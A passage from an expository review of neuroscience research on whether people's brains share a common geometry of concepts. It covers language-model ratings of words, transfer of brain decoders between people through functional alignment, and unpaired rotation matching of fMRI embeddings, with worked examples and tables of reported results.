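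Ratings from people and from all five models predicted the listeners' activity better than random ratings with the same word timing, which makes timing an unlikely explanation. The people's ratings and the models' did not differ significantly in how well they predicted it. But Hong and colleagues found differences in which pairs of brain regions each dimension linked. For every set of ratings, they calculated how dissimilar the ten dimensions were in the pairs they linked, then compared the resulting tables by RSA. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 resembled the human pattern more closely than GPT-3.5 did, although none matched it fully. The animacy dimension differed most from the human pattern.

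The comparison uses the geometry of ten dimensions, not of the words, and it draws on the models' answers to a questionnaire, not their embeddings. A model might give an unusual rating for animacy even if its embeddings separated animals from objects much as a brain does. The comparison also shows, more directly than the other experiments, that two descriptions of word meaning can predict brain activity equally well but be organised differently.

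Hong and colleagues attribute the differences in animacy, emotion and socialness to the models' lack of bodily and social experience. For emotion, however, the models' ratings may have captured something about the listeners' responses that 20 people's ratings of isolated words missed. Hong and colleagues measured convergence as the share of the predicted variation in brain activity that human ratings could explain without the model's ratings. Emotion scored lowest because all five models' emotion ratings improved the prediction of the listeners' brain activity beyond what the human ratings achieved.

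## Moving a brain decoder from one person to another

If two people arrange concepts in similar ways, a decoder fitted to one person should also work on the other, once the researcher has corrected for the differences between their brains. Researchers mostly want this transfer because fitting a decoder can take many hours of scans from each person. How strongly it supports shared meaning depends on how much correction the decoder needs and where the information for that correction comes from.

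### Why a decoder fails on someone else

Brains differ in size and folding. Software can align everyone's scans to a standard brain, but this only lines up the large areas, and the fine pattern of responses within an area still differs from person to person. Recordings from implanted electrodes are even harder to match across people, because doctors choose the number and position of electrodes to suit each patient.

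Suppose two people each have two recording sites, and their responses to four words are as follows.

| Word | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (−1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| wolf | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) |
| car | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| truck | (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |

A decoder can tell vehicles from animals in the first person's responses by checking whether the first number is positive. Applied to the second person's responses, this rule labels dog and car as vehicles, and wolf and truck as animals, which is no better than guessing. Yet all six distances between the words are the same in both people, because the second person's responses are the first person's rotated by 90 degrees.

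Similarly, in real scans, two people's geometries partly agreed but their coordinates hardly corresponded. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people each looked at up to 10,000 photographs during fMRI. When they compressed each person's responses and compared the distances between them, the average RSA correlation between two people was 0.39. But when they took one person's response to a photograph and looked for the closest response in the other person, the right photograph ranked 189th out of 515 on average, compared with 258th for guessing.

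Decoders trained on several people still perform worse on new people. *MindAligner* (2025) cites a 50 per cent drop in performance when UniBrain, one such decoder, was used on people outside its training group.

### Matching people by the same film or podcast

Functional alignment matches brain responses across people by what evokes them instead of by anatomy. The best-known method is hyperalignment, which James Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011. Everyone watches the same film, so the researcher can pair different people's responses from the same moment. Procrustes analysis then finds the rotation or reflection that best maps one person's responses onto another's.

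In the example, both people's responses to "dog" and "car" are enough to find the turn. Only a quarter turn back takes the second person's (0.5, −1.5) to (−1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, −0.5). The same turn takes the second person's response to "truck" from (−0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5), which matches the first person's response exactly, even though "truck" was not used in the fitting. The first person's decoder therefore works on the second person's responses once they are turned.

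This success with a new word is evidence of shared geometry, because a rotation fitted to two words would usually misplace a third if the distances differed. But the researcher had to know which word each response belonged to, because the distances in this rectangle do not show which corners are animals and which are vehicles.

The shared response model (SRM), which dates from 2015, combines alignment with compression. Let Xᵢ be the table of person i's responses, with a row for each electrode and a column for each word. The model looks for one shared table S, with only k rows, and a matrix Wᵢ for each person that converts the shared responses into that person's own:

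minimise Σ ‖Xᵢ − WᵢS‖²  subject to WᵢᵀWᵢ = I

One way to solve this is to alternate between two steps. Given a first guess at the matrices, each person's data can be converted into the shared space and averaged:

S = (1/m) Σ WᵢᵀXᵢ

where m is the number of people. With S held fixed, finding the best Wᵢ for each person is again a Procrustes problem. The new matrices give a better average, which gives better matrices, and so on until they stop changing. To add a new person, the researcher keeps S as it is and fits only that person's matrix, using responses to the same words. New recordings from that person then enter the shared space as WᵀX, and a decoder fitted to the others can read them.

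Averaging across people keeps the activity that everyone shares at a given word and cancels much of the activity that occurs in only one person. The SRM tests less of each person's geometry than hyperalignment with a full rotation does. The condition WᵢᵀWᵢ = I prevents stretching within the shared space, but k is usually smaller than the number of electrodes, so the model drops the directions outside that space. Two people could match closely in those k dimensions and differ in the rest.

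Bhattacharjee, Zada and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment with large language models*, applied the SRM to eight epilepsy patients who listened to the same 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The patients had 184 language-sensitive electrodes in total, but one patient had only eight, which limited the shared space to eight dimensions. They used five. A linear map from GPT-2 XL's embeddings predicted the shared responses to a left-out part of the podcast, with a correlation that peaked at 0.405 about 200 milliseconds after a word. Compressing all the electrodes to five dimensions without matching responses across patients gave significantly worse predictions, and shuffling the embeddings reduced the correlation to about zero.

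They then converted each person's shared responses back into electrode signals. The average peak correlation with GPT-2's predictions rose 37 per cent, from 0.188 for the original recordings to 0.257 for the converted ones. Prediction improved significantly at 131 of the 184 electrodes, with the largest gains in the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri, two regions important for understanding language.

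Alignment between people improves their alignment with language models, as the title claims, only in the sense that GPT-2 predicts the common part of people's brain activity better than the rest. The embeddings stayed the same, and the recordings they had to predict were filtered to keep only what listeners have in common. That common part may include shared meaning, but it also includes everything else that the same audio causes in every listener, such as responses to the speed of speech or to a word's position in its sentence, which accounted for so much in the data that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed.

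In the more direct test of transfer, Bhattacharjee and colleagues left out one of the eight patients and estimated the shared space and the encoding model from the other seven. They then used the eighth patient's responses to part of the podcast to map that patient into the shared space, and predicted the patient's responses to the rest of the podcast. The predictions were about as accurate as those of models fitted to single patients.

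Heo, Wisniewska and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Semantic Decoding with Shared-Space Alignment for Generalized Neural Representation Learning*, used the same podcast recordings to predict in the other direction, from brain to model. They trained a small neural network to predict GPT-2's embedding of each word from the shared responses, then used it on a left-out patient without retraining. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5.

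| Method | Patients used to train the decoder | Left-out patient |
|---|---|---|
| SRM | 0.671 | 0.662 |
| Compression, then hyperalignment | 0.656 | 0.640 |
| Compression without alignment | 0.637 | 0.553 |

With the SRM, the decoder lost almost no accuracy when moved to a new person, whereas without alignment it lost most of its advantage over guessing. But it was not very accurate even for the patients it was trained on. The right word was among its ten best guesses 5.5 per cent of the time for those patients and 5.1 per cent of the time for the left-out patient.

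That patient also had to hear the same podcast as the others. Heo and colleagues used four fifths of it, about 24 minutes, to fit the patient's matrix. Unlike Goldstein and colleagues, they kept repeated words, so a word in the test part could also have occurred in the training part. The decoder may then have recognised the typical response to that word. For this to work, people's responses to the word would still have to correspond after alignment, but the relations between different words would not have to match.

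### Decoding a story through another person's brain

Decoders of this kind choose among candidate words. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, built one that produces running text from fMRI. An encoding model, fitted to one person, predicts how that person's brain would respond to any words. The decoder builds several candidate sentences word by word and keeps those whose predicted responses best match the scan, a procedure called beam search. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) describes this procedure when comparing the decoder with its own.

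Fitting the encoding model takes many hours of scans of the person whose brain will be decoded. Tang and colleagues showed that this person had to cooperate both when the decoder was fitted and when it was used.

Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, replaced most of those hours with other people's data. They scanned three people and decoded each person's brain activity using the other two as references. They trained the references' decoders on brain responses to ten hours of stories. To connect the brains, all three people heard up to 320 minutes of stories and watched 70 minutes of silent films. Tang and Huth then fitted linear models that predict each voxel in a reference brain from many voxels in the brain to be decoded. When the person being decoded heard a new story, these models converted the scan into the response expected from each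 reference brain, and the references' decoders turned it into words.

They used a language model to score how similar the text's words were in meaning to those of the actual story, and expressed the score in standard deviations above chance.

| Decoder | Data from the person decoded | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the same person | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 |
| Fitted to others, aligned with stories | 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 |
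| Fitted to others, aligned with films | 70 minutes of silent films | 8.3 |

The borrowed decoders therefore reached 60 and 54 per cent of the score of a personal one, with less than an eighth of the data. These percentages compare how far the decoders scored above chance, not the share of words they recovered. The borrowed decoders conveyed the meaning of the story less precisely and less consistently than the personal one. But when Tang and Huth gave both kinds of decoder the same amount of data from the person, from about eight minutes upwards, the borrowed ones did better.

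The film result is the most interesting for shared meaning because a link between two brains that carried only sounds or the timing of speech could not be learned from silent films. The voxels must correspond in something that both films and stories evoke, and the natural candidate is what they are about. *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, the 2025 journal version, points to a medical use. People who have lost the ability to produce language often have trouble understanding it too, and they could watch films instead of listening to stories.

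Another possible explanation is that the participants silently narrated the films, so that words provided the link in both cases. A reviewer of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* noted that people may picture a scene as they read about it, or describe a picture to themselves as they look at it. The participants would still have to narrate the films in similar ways, which itself suggests that they understood them alike, but the result would then be weaker evidence about concepts that exist apart from language. The sample also included only three people, and success with a general linear map does not establish that the distances match.

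*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition* also suggests that other people's data don't fully replace more data from the same person. It used 13.5 hours of data from each of eight participants, and its decoder improved more with additional hours per person than with additional people.

### When people saw different pictures

Picture decoders developed similarly. MindEye2, which Paul Scotti and colleagues published in 2024, was trained on data from several NSD participants together and then adapted to a new one with an hour of scans. Like most recent picture decoders, it mapped brain activity to the features of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. *Sample-Efficient Decoding of Visual Stimuli from fMRI Through Inter-Individual Functional Alignment* compared functional with anatomical alignment for videos and still images. For people whose data weren't used to train the decoder, functional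 alignment halved the median rank of the correct stimulus.

All these methods except MindEye2's require two people to have had the same stimuli, which rules out most existing recordings. *Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data* (Wasserman, Beliy and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *NeuroImage* in 2026) describes a method without this requirement. Wasserman and colleagues trained a neural network for each person to predict the brain's response to any picture, using only pictures that person had seen. If the first person saw a picture and the second did not, they paired the first person's recorded response, F₁, with the second network's prediction, E₂. If neither saw it, they paired the two networks' predictions, E₁ and E₂. They then fitted a linear map T from the first brain to the second by making T(F₁) close to E₂ for the first kind of picture and T(E₁) close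 to E₂ for the second.

They tested T on all 56 ordered pairs of the eight NSD participants, using real responses to 300 pictures that all eight had seen. The score is the correlation between one person's converted response and the other's recorded response.

| Recorded responses used to fit the map | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 200 to pictures both people saw | 0.385 |
| 700 to pictures only one person saw | 0.407 |
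| 700 to pictures both people saw | 0.429 |
| 1,600 to pictures only one person saw | 0.435 |

The maps fitted to unshared pictures also used predictions for 6,000 pictures that none of the participants had seen. Even with 200 unshared pictures, the method outperformed anatomical alignment by up to 75 per cent.

"No shared data" is accurate about the scans, but the method still relies on paired responses. Both networks receive the same picture, so their predictions form a pair just as two recorded responses would. A picture of a lighthouse supplies the correspondence, as it does in hyperalignment, but the second person doesn't have to look at it. The final test used recorded responses from both people, so good scores cannot come merely from the two networks agreeing with each other. T is again a general linear map, so the distances between responses may still differ from one person to the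 other.

### One decoder for eight datasets

*Many Brains, One Geometry* (Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues, 2026) combined eight fMRI datasets from different laboratories, covering 77 people and more than 160,000 pictures and videos. Its decoder divides each brain into 379 regions using a standard atlas. A small network turns the activity in each region into 512 numbers, and a transformer combines the regions into a single vector of the same length. Training moves this vector towards CLIP's embedding of what the person was looking at and away from CLIP's embeddings of other pictures. For a video, the target is the embedding of the middle frame.

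The correspondence between people comes from the atlas, which matches parts of one brain to parts of another, and from CLIP, which sets the target for the response to each picture. The participants did not need to see the same pictures, although some did.

To test transfer, Khajehnejad and colleagues left out one dataset at a time and trained on the others, beginning with a small pool and adding one dataset at each step. They report relative gains in top-10 accuracy of between 10.9 and 92.1 per cent from the first training step to the last on the seven left-out datasets. A gain of 92.1 per cent could be a rise from 1 to 1.9 per cent or from 20 to 38 per cent, and they do not give the accuracies for the left-out datasets needed to distinguish these cases. Each step also increased both the amount of data and its variety, so the gains cannot be attributed to variety alone. Because 16 of the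 77 people took part in more than one study, leaving out a dataset did not always leave out its participants.

They do report absolute scores for a decoder trained on all the datasets together and tested on new pictures. It succeeded if the right picture, out of 12,819, was among its ten best guesses. Random guessing would succeed 0.08 per cent of the time. The third column of the table gives the score of an imaginary decoder that recognises only which dataset a scan comes from and guesses among that dataset's test pictures.

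| Dataset | Top-10 accuracy, dataset used in training | Recognising only the dataset | Relative gain, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMD | 38.1% | about 10% | 69.0% |
| NSD | 21.7% | about 1% | 92.1% |
| THINGS | 8.7% | about 10% | 25.3% |
| GOD | 8.6% | about 20% | 10.9% |
| BOLD5000 | 6.6% | about 9% | 60.9% |
| Deeprecon | 5.6% | about 20% | 11.7% |
| NOD | 0.3% | about 0.1% | 32.0% |

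The imaginary decoder would do better than the real one on four of the seven datasets. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that beating random guesses does not rule out such cues, and they also ranked each scan against pictures from its own dataset only. The average for GOD was then 48.3 per cent, compared with about 20 for guessing, so the decoder can distinguish pictures within a dataset. It beat a simple ridge regression on six of the seven datasets, but on NOD, which has 30 participants, it scored 8.1 per cent and ridge regression scored 12.8.

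The claim of "one geometry" rests on a further analysis. Khajehnejad and colleagues sorted the pictures into groups such as portraits, trains and marine life, averaged the decoder's output for each group, and measured the distances between groups in each dataset. They then compared these distances across datasets. For the five pairs of datasets with enough groups in common, the rank correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.88. These values are high for brain data, but they describe the output of a decoder that had learned to reproduce CLIP's embeddings.

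### When an AI model supplies the space

Suppose two people each have their own decoder, trained to output CLIP's vector for whatever that person sees. If both decoders worked perfectly, they would output identical vectors whenever the two people saw the same picture. The RSA correlation between the decoders' outputs would then be exactly 1, regardless of how each brain arranged the pictures.

Suppose one person's responses to dog, wolf, car and truck form the original rectangle, and another person's form the version with the horizontal coordinate cut to a tenth, which puts dog closest to car instead of wolf. If the target is the original rectangle, the first person's decoder can leave the responses unchanged, and the second person's can multiply the horizontal coordinate by ten. Both decoders then output the same four points, and anyone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that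 the two people organise these concepts identically.

Real decoders make errors, but these errors may not reveal the difference. When a regression cannot predict a feature well, it tends to output a value close to the feature's average, so fine distinctions shrink and CLIP's broad categories remain. Two poor decoders may then separate animals from vehicles in much the same way, and this kind of similarity dominates an RSA score.

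Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the features of four AI models from each NSD participant's responses, and compared the predictions between people. They also learned embeddings from each person's brain data alone, by training an encoder to give similar vectors to repeated viewings of the same picture. They then aligned these embeddings between people with a rotation fitted to shared pictures. They tested both methods on 515 new pictures.

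| Space in which people were compared | Mean rank | Top-1 accuracy | RSA correlation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of ViT, a vision model | 5.5 | 48% | 0.73 |
| Features of CLIP | 6.6 | 44% | 0.70 |
| Features of DINOv2 | 7.0 | 47% | 0.67 |
| Features of MiniLM, a language model | 7.9 | 35% | 0.76 |
| Embeddings from brain data alone | 1.7 | 88% | 0.63 |

People's geometries agreed most in the language model's space, where retrieving the right picture was least accurate, and least in the space learned from their own brains, where it was most accurate. If the high RSA correlations reflected a finer match between people, retrieval should have been better in the language model's space. The model's features probably impose a common arrangement, which raises the correlations, and lose details that the brains share, which makes retrieval worse. Noise may also explain part of the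 difference in correlation, because regression onto a model's features can remove noise that lowers the correlation between embeddings learned from the brain.

A decoder that works on new pictures shows that the brain responses contain information about the features it predicts. If the same decoder works on several people, their brains carry this information in a similar form, at least after alignment. But this would hold for any feature that can be decoded from everyone's responses, and a different target model would give the group a different "shared" geometry. This problem also applies to Wang (2025), whose decoder maps recordings from 159 people who speak four languages into the space of one multilingual language model.

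Khajehnejad and colleagues accept that their analysis does not separate the structure that CLIP imposes from the structure in the brain. They suggest measuring distances in the raw brain responses, inside the decoder and in its output, and comparing each set with distances in CLIP, in vision models trained independently of CLIP, and in people's similarity judgements. If the raw responses agreed between people in ways that CLIP does not predict, CLIP could not be the source of that agreement. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues instead keep AI models out of the alignment. They also try to match people's embeddings without using shared pictures to identify which responses correspond.

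## Matching people's brain responses from geometry alone

Hyperalignment relies on a film that everyone has watched, and some decoders rely on CLIP's features. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tried to match people's brain responses without either. They learned each person's embedding from that person's scans alone, then looked for the rotation between two people's embeddings using only the distances between points within each one. This applies the strong Platonic hypothesis to people instead of text encoders. If this works, two people's responses to pictures are arranged so similarly that the arrangement alone is enough to identify which responses correspond.

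### An embedding from repeated viewings

The Natural Scenes Dataset suits this test because its participants mostly saw different pictures. All eight people saw the same 1,000 photographs, but only one person saw each of the others (*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, 2025). The participants kept their eyes on the centre of each picture and indicated whether they had seen it before. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues learned the embeddings and rotations from the unshared photographs and tested them on the 515 shared photographs that everyone had seen three times.

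The repeated viewings replace an outside reference. A person's response to a photograph of a dog varies between viewings, but whatever stays the same is probably due to the photograph. The encoder, which turns scans into embeddings, estimates this stable part in four steps.

It starts with about 85,000 voxels in the visual cortex and neighbouring higher areas. Each voxel gets a weight equal to the average correlation between its responses on different viewings, so unreliable voxels count for less. Principal component analysis then compresses the weighted responses to the 768 directions in which they vary most. From these, canonical correlation analysis finds 128 combinations whose values agree best across viewings. Finally, a small neural network adjusts the 128 numbers to reduce a contrastive loss, whose standard form is

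L = −log [ exp(cos(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(a, c)/τ) ]

Here a and b are the embeddings of two viewings of the same picture. The sum runs over b and the embeddings of other pictures, and τ controls the weight of other pictures' embeddings that are close to a. The loss is small when a is much closer to b than to the embedding of any other picture.

To check the encoder, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used a person's brain response to one viewing of a test picture to find the same person's response to another viewing of it. The right picture came first 7 per cent of the time with the original fMRI responses, at a mean rank of 144 out of 515, and 82 per cent of the time with the embeddings, at a mean rank of 5.28. The rate with the embeddings ranged from 99 per cent for the first participant to 62 per cent for the eighth.

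The encoder uses no information about other people, so the method avoids labels that link one person's scans to another's. It still relies on labels within each person, which identify the scans that came from the same photograph.

The neural network also changes the geometry considerably. Adding it to the encoder raised the RSA correlation between two viewings by the same person from 0.23 to 0.53, but raised top-1 accuracy only from 0.73 to 0.82. Any agreement between people is therefore between embeddings shaped by the same procedure, not between the original patterns of brain activity.

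### From clusters to rotations

To match two people, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues adapted Dar's mini-vec2vec, with clusters of pictures as the landmarks instead of clusters of texts.

After each update, they replace the averaged map with the closest orthogonal one, so their final map, unlike Dar's, can't stretch or shrink the geometry. They also combine the map from the first person to the second with the reverse of the map from the second to the first, which makes the two directions agree.

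With more than two people, the maps can be checked against one another. Mapping a response from the first person to the second, on to the third and back to the first should return it to its starting point:

R₁₂ R₂₃ R₃₁ = I

This property is called cycle consistency, and checking it doesn't require knowing which pictures match. Suppose the maps were rotations in a plane, with estimated angles of 90, 40 and −124 degrees. Applying all three would leave the response 6 degrees from where it started, so at least one estimate must be wrong. If all three are equally reliable, the best correction subtracts 2 degrees from each, giving 88, 38 and −126.

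Synchronisation makes this kind of correction for all eight people at once. It looks for one map Rₛ per person, from that person's space into a common space, such that

Rₛₜ ≈ Rₛ Rₜᵀ

for every pair of people s and t. Maps of this form are automatically consistent, because R₁R₂ᵀ · R₂R₃ᵀ · R₃R₁ᵀ = I. To find them, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues place all the pairwise maps in a single matrix with 8 × 128 rows and columns, calculate its 128 leading eigenvectors, and replace each person's block of these with the nearest orthogonal map.

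Evidence that people share a space has to come from pictures that the method did not use. The maps' consistency is not evidence, because synchronisation produces consistent maps even from bad estimates.

### Finding the same photograph in another brain

For the main test, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues averaged each person's embeddings over the three viewings of a picture. They mapped one person's embedding into another's space and ranked the 515 candidates by closeness. The results are averages over all 56 ordered pairs of people.

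| Method | What links the two people | Mean rank | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | 258 | 0.002 |
| Compressed responses without alignment | Nothing | 189 | 0.007 |
| Optimal transport on the test embeddings | Distances only | 81 | 0.47 |
| Regression onto the features of ViT | A vision model | 5.5 | 0.48 |
| Pairwise rotations | Distances only | 2.70 | 0.78 |
| Rotations after synchronisation | Distances only | 2.11 | 0.82 |
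| Rotation fitted to paired data | Up to 485 shared pictures | 1.7 | 0.88 |

The unpaired rotations performed nearly as well as the paired one, so labels linking the two people would have added fairly little. They also did much better than the vision model's features, which makes it hard to attribute the match to structure borrowed from an AI model. Optimal transport, a method for pairing the 515 pictures directly so that their distances agree, was much less successful. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues learned the rotations from thousands of pictures per person, far more than were available for optimal transport.

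The improvement from synchronisation suggests that errors in the pairwise maps partly cancel out, as they would if the maps were noisy estimates of a common arrangement. In the common space, the mean rank of the right picture was lowest between the first two participants, at 1.04, and highest when mapping from the second participant to the fifth, at 4.56. The right picture ranked below tenth in only 2.6 per cent of cases.

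These results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues shuffled the picture labels 10,000 times, and no shuffle did as well as the real labels. The mean rank stayed between 1.9 and 2.3 whichever participant's comparisons were left out. But eight people is a small sample, and the approximate 95 per cent interval for top-1 accuracy is 0.73 to 0.91, accounting for differences between participants.

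### Results from an average run

The procedure starts from random choices and sometimes finds a poor match. In the original version of the paper, from May 2026, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues ran it ten times for each ordered pair of people and reported the run that did best on the test pictures, which gave a mean rank of 2.56. But choosing the best run requires knowing which pictures match, and the method is supposed to work without that knowledge. Averaging the rotations from all ten runs avoided the problem but worsened the mean rank to 4.61.

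Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* and reran the comparison, averaging over ten runs instead of choosing the best. Their score is the share of wrong candidates that come closer than the right one, so 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5. The original method scored 0.035, with a standard deviation of 0.041. If the candidates were the same 515 pictures, this score corresponds to a mean rank of about 19, much worse than the figure from the best run.

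The revised paper answers much of this objection by selecting the rotations without supervision. The figures of 2.70 and 2.11 in the table come from this version. Over 100 repetitions of the selection, the pairwise mean rank stayed between 2.67 and 2.77. A good match can therefore be found without the answers, although a single run of the matching procedure may miss it.

Schnaus and colleagues also tried their own method, which pairs individual items one to one instead of averaging neighbours, and refits an orthogonal map after each round of pairing. It scored 0.033 on the brain embeddings. Because the two methods gave similar results, the match is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of mini-vec2vec. This appears to be the only independent rerun so far, but it used the same eight people and the same kind of encoder, so a replication would need scans of other people.

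Their method also puts brains and models on the same scale:

| Systems matched without paired data | Average share of wrong candidates ranked above the right one |
|---|---|
| Two text encoders | 0.000 |
| Two people's brain embeddings | 0.033 |
| Vision and language models, 21 combinations | 0.154 |
| The same models, with photographs and captions from different collections | 0.236 |

By this measure, people score between two text encoders and an average pair of vision and language models. But the model pairs' scores vary widely. DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3 scored 0.020, better than the average for people, when Qwen3 was prompted to imagine the scene in each caption. Noise in the scans and failed runs both worsen the brains' scores, so the ranking is weak evidence of whose underlying geometries are more alike.

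The possible shortcut in the last row of the table arises when two people see random samples from one collection of photographs. The same kinds of scene then appear in both samples in similar proportions, which makes the clusters easier to match. Schnaus and colleagues found that vision and language models could still be matched when the photographs and captions came from different collections, though less accurately. Nobody seems to have tried this with brains, for example by matching the responses of someone who saw street scenes with those of someone who saw museum objects.

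Researchers need shared inputs to confirm even a successful match. Across pairs of systems from medicine, biology, astronomy and other fields, similarity measured by CKA explained 69 per cent of the variation in how well unpaired matching worked. But calculating CKA requires paired data, and Schnaus and colleagues know of no reliable way to predict success without it. In the brain study, the researchers did not use the 515 shared photographs to learn the rotations, but they needed them to check that the rotations were right.

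### Matching a model to a brain

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues next asked whether AI models match the brain embeddings as well as people match one another. They gave the models an advantage by using paired data. For each participant, they fitted a map from a model's embeddings to the brain embeddings using the pictures that person had seen, then tested it on the 515 shared pictures. MiniLM, the only language model of the four, received captions instead of pictures.

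The researchers fitted two kinds of map from the models' embeddings to the 128-dimensional brain embeddings. An ordinary rotation can't connect them because the models' embeddings have more dimensions. The first kind, a semi-orthogonal map, is the closest equivalent to a rotation. It keeps 128 directions of the model's space without stretching them and drops the others. The second kind, ridge regression, can also stretch and shrink directions.

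| Model | Mean rank, semi-orthogonal | Top-1, semi-orthogonal | Mean rank, ridge | Top-1, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 13.33 | 0.29 | 8.85 | 0.41 |
| CLIP | 21.65 | 0.23 | 7.86 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | 22.71 | 0.24 | 5.86 | 0.51 |
| MiniLM | 35.62 | 0.08 | 27.05 | 0.11 |

The difference between prediction and geometry is especially clear in DINOv2. Its features predict the brain embeddings better than any other model's when the map can stretch them, but worse than ViT's and CLIP's when it can't. DINOv2 seems to contain much of the information that identifies a picture in the brain, but to scale its features differently than the brain does.

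Even with paired data, ridge regression between a model and a person did worse than a rotation between two people found without paired data. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues conclude that people's representations are related by nearly distance-preserving maps and that the tested models' representations are not related to people's in this way. Noise can't easily explain the gap. A model gives the same embedding every time it processes the same picture, while both people's brain responses are noisy, so noise should have lowered the match between two people more than the match between a model and a person.

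But the comparison is also uneven because all eight brain embeddings come from one encoder design, with the same number of dimensions and the same contrastive loss. For each person, this loss pulls viewings of the same picture together and pushes different pictures apart, which could make the distances between pictures more alike across people than they were in the original scans. The models had other training goals, and their embeddings did not go through an equivalent procedure. A fairer test would compress and adjust the models' embeddings in the same way, or compare people and models using brain responses that no contrastive network had changed.

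Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used each model's final layer, which also puts the models at a disadvantage. In language models, the middle layers usually predict brain activity best. This pattern is common enough that Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2026) made it one of two hypotheses in *Brain–Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies. In vision models, the final layer may leave out details that earlier layers and the early visual cortex both represent. Searching over layers would probably raise the models' scores, but the results would need the kind of correction that Gröger and colleagues apply to such searches.

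The semi-orthogonal map discards most of a large model's dimensions, so it preserves distances only within the part it keeps. A rotation between two people's embeddings discards nothing because both have 128 dimensions.

Results from a larger set of models give mixed support to the claim that models approach a common representation as they grow. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues predicted each model's features from a person's scans and used the predicted features to match two viewings of the same picture. Among the DINOv2 models, the largest did worse than the smallest, with a mean rank of 42.3 compared with 24.8 (lower is better). Among ordinary ViT models, the mean rank improved from 25.3 for the smallest to 20.3 for the largest. Larger models often have more features to predict, which may explain some of the decline for DINOv2, but these results show no general tendency for size to bring a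 model closer to the brain.

The results support the claim that, with this encoder, people's visual responses match one another more closely than they match the final layers of these four models. They don't show that this is true for every layer of every model.

### Accurate retrieval without equal distances

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues call the people's embeddings approximately isometric, meaning that the distance between two pictures is about the same in every person's space:

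‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ ≈ ‖z′ᵢ − z′ⱼ‖

They infer this mainly from the success of the rotations. But a rotation preserves distances by definition, whether or not the two people's distances agree. Retrieval only requires the right picture to end up closer than the 514 others, which leaves considerable room for error in 128 dimensions.

The RSA correlation between two people's embeddings, which measures the distances more directly, was 0.63. This is high for fMRI but well below 1, though noise alone could account for much of the difference. Two viewings by the first participant had an RSA correlation of only 0.60, even though the right picture ranked first 99 per cent of the time.

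A rough calculation suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. Averaged over all participants, the correlation between two single viewings was 0.53. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable an average of k measurements is when single measurements have a correlation of r:

rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.53 and k = 3, the result is 0.77, so two people with identical geometries might be expected to reach about that value with three viewings each. The observed value was 0.63. The estimate is approximate because averaging embeddings is not quite the same as averaging distances, but it suggests that people share most of the geometry the scans can measure and differ in part of it.

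A direct test of isometry would check whether the distances between responses to the same pictures differ more between two people than between two sets of viewings by one person. If they do not, the remaining mismatch could be noise. The differences might also be concentrated in certain kinds of picture, which an average correlation would not show.

### From photographs to concepts

The match between people would be evidence of similar concepts if it came from what the pictures are about, but it could also come from the basic layout of the visual system, which people share. The participants all looked at the centre of each photograph, so a dog on the left would stimulate the corresponding part of the visual cortex in everyone, whatever they knew or believed about dogs.

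The encoder's results for different brain regions show how much such visual detail could contribute. Using V1 alone, it identified another viewing of the same picture by the same person 54 per cent of the time. This rose to 74 per cent with the early visual areas V1 to V4 and 82 per cent with the full set of regions. V1 responds largely to local features such as edges and contrast, so much of the information that identifies a photograph does not depend on a concept of what it shows. These figures are for matching within a person. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues would have to repeat the matching between people region by region to find out how much the higher areas contribute to it.

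The task also gave participants little reason to think about categories. They may have recognised a photograph they had seen before by an unusual colour or arrangement as much as by its subject. The experiment doesn't measure inferences or judgements, so a child and a vet could have closely matching responses to photographs of dogs and still draw very different conclusions from them.

Matching responses to different pictures of the same thing would be a better test. A researcher could map one person's response to a dog on the left of a picture and check whether it lands near the other person's response to a different dog on the right, rather than near their response to a cat on the left. Success would show that the match extends beyond the details of one photograph, though only for visible categories.

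Abstract concepts such as "justice" or "willingly" are harder to study this way because no picture corresponds to them. Using words would avoid the visual layout problem, but each participant would have to read or hear many of them several times, and responses to words may be less stable than responses to photographs. Schnaus and colleagues tried unpaired matching between MEG recordings and text embeddings, and it performed no better than chance. But they tested it on only 149 words and compared brain recordings with a model instead of with another person, so this failure doesn't settle whether two people's concepts could be matched. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also leave open whether their result would hold for noisier recordings, smaller datasets or higher-level cognitive tasks.

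## People who differ in language, senses or concepts

People whose brain responses match closely usually have much in common. They may speak the same language, see the same colours and have grown up with the same animals, and any of these could explain why their geometries agree. Comparing people who differ in one of these respects helps show how much it contributes to the agreement.

### One story in three languages

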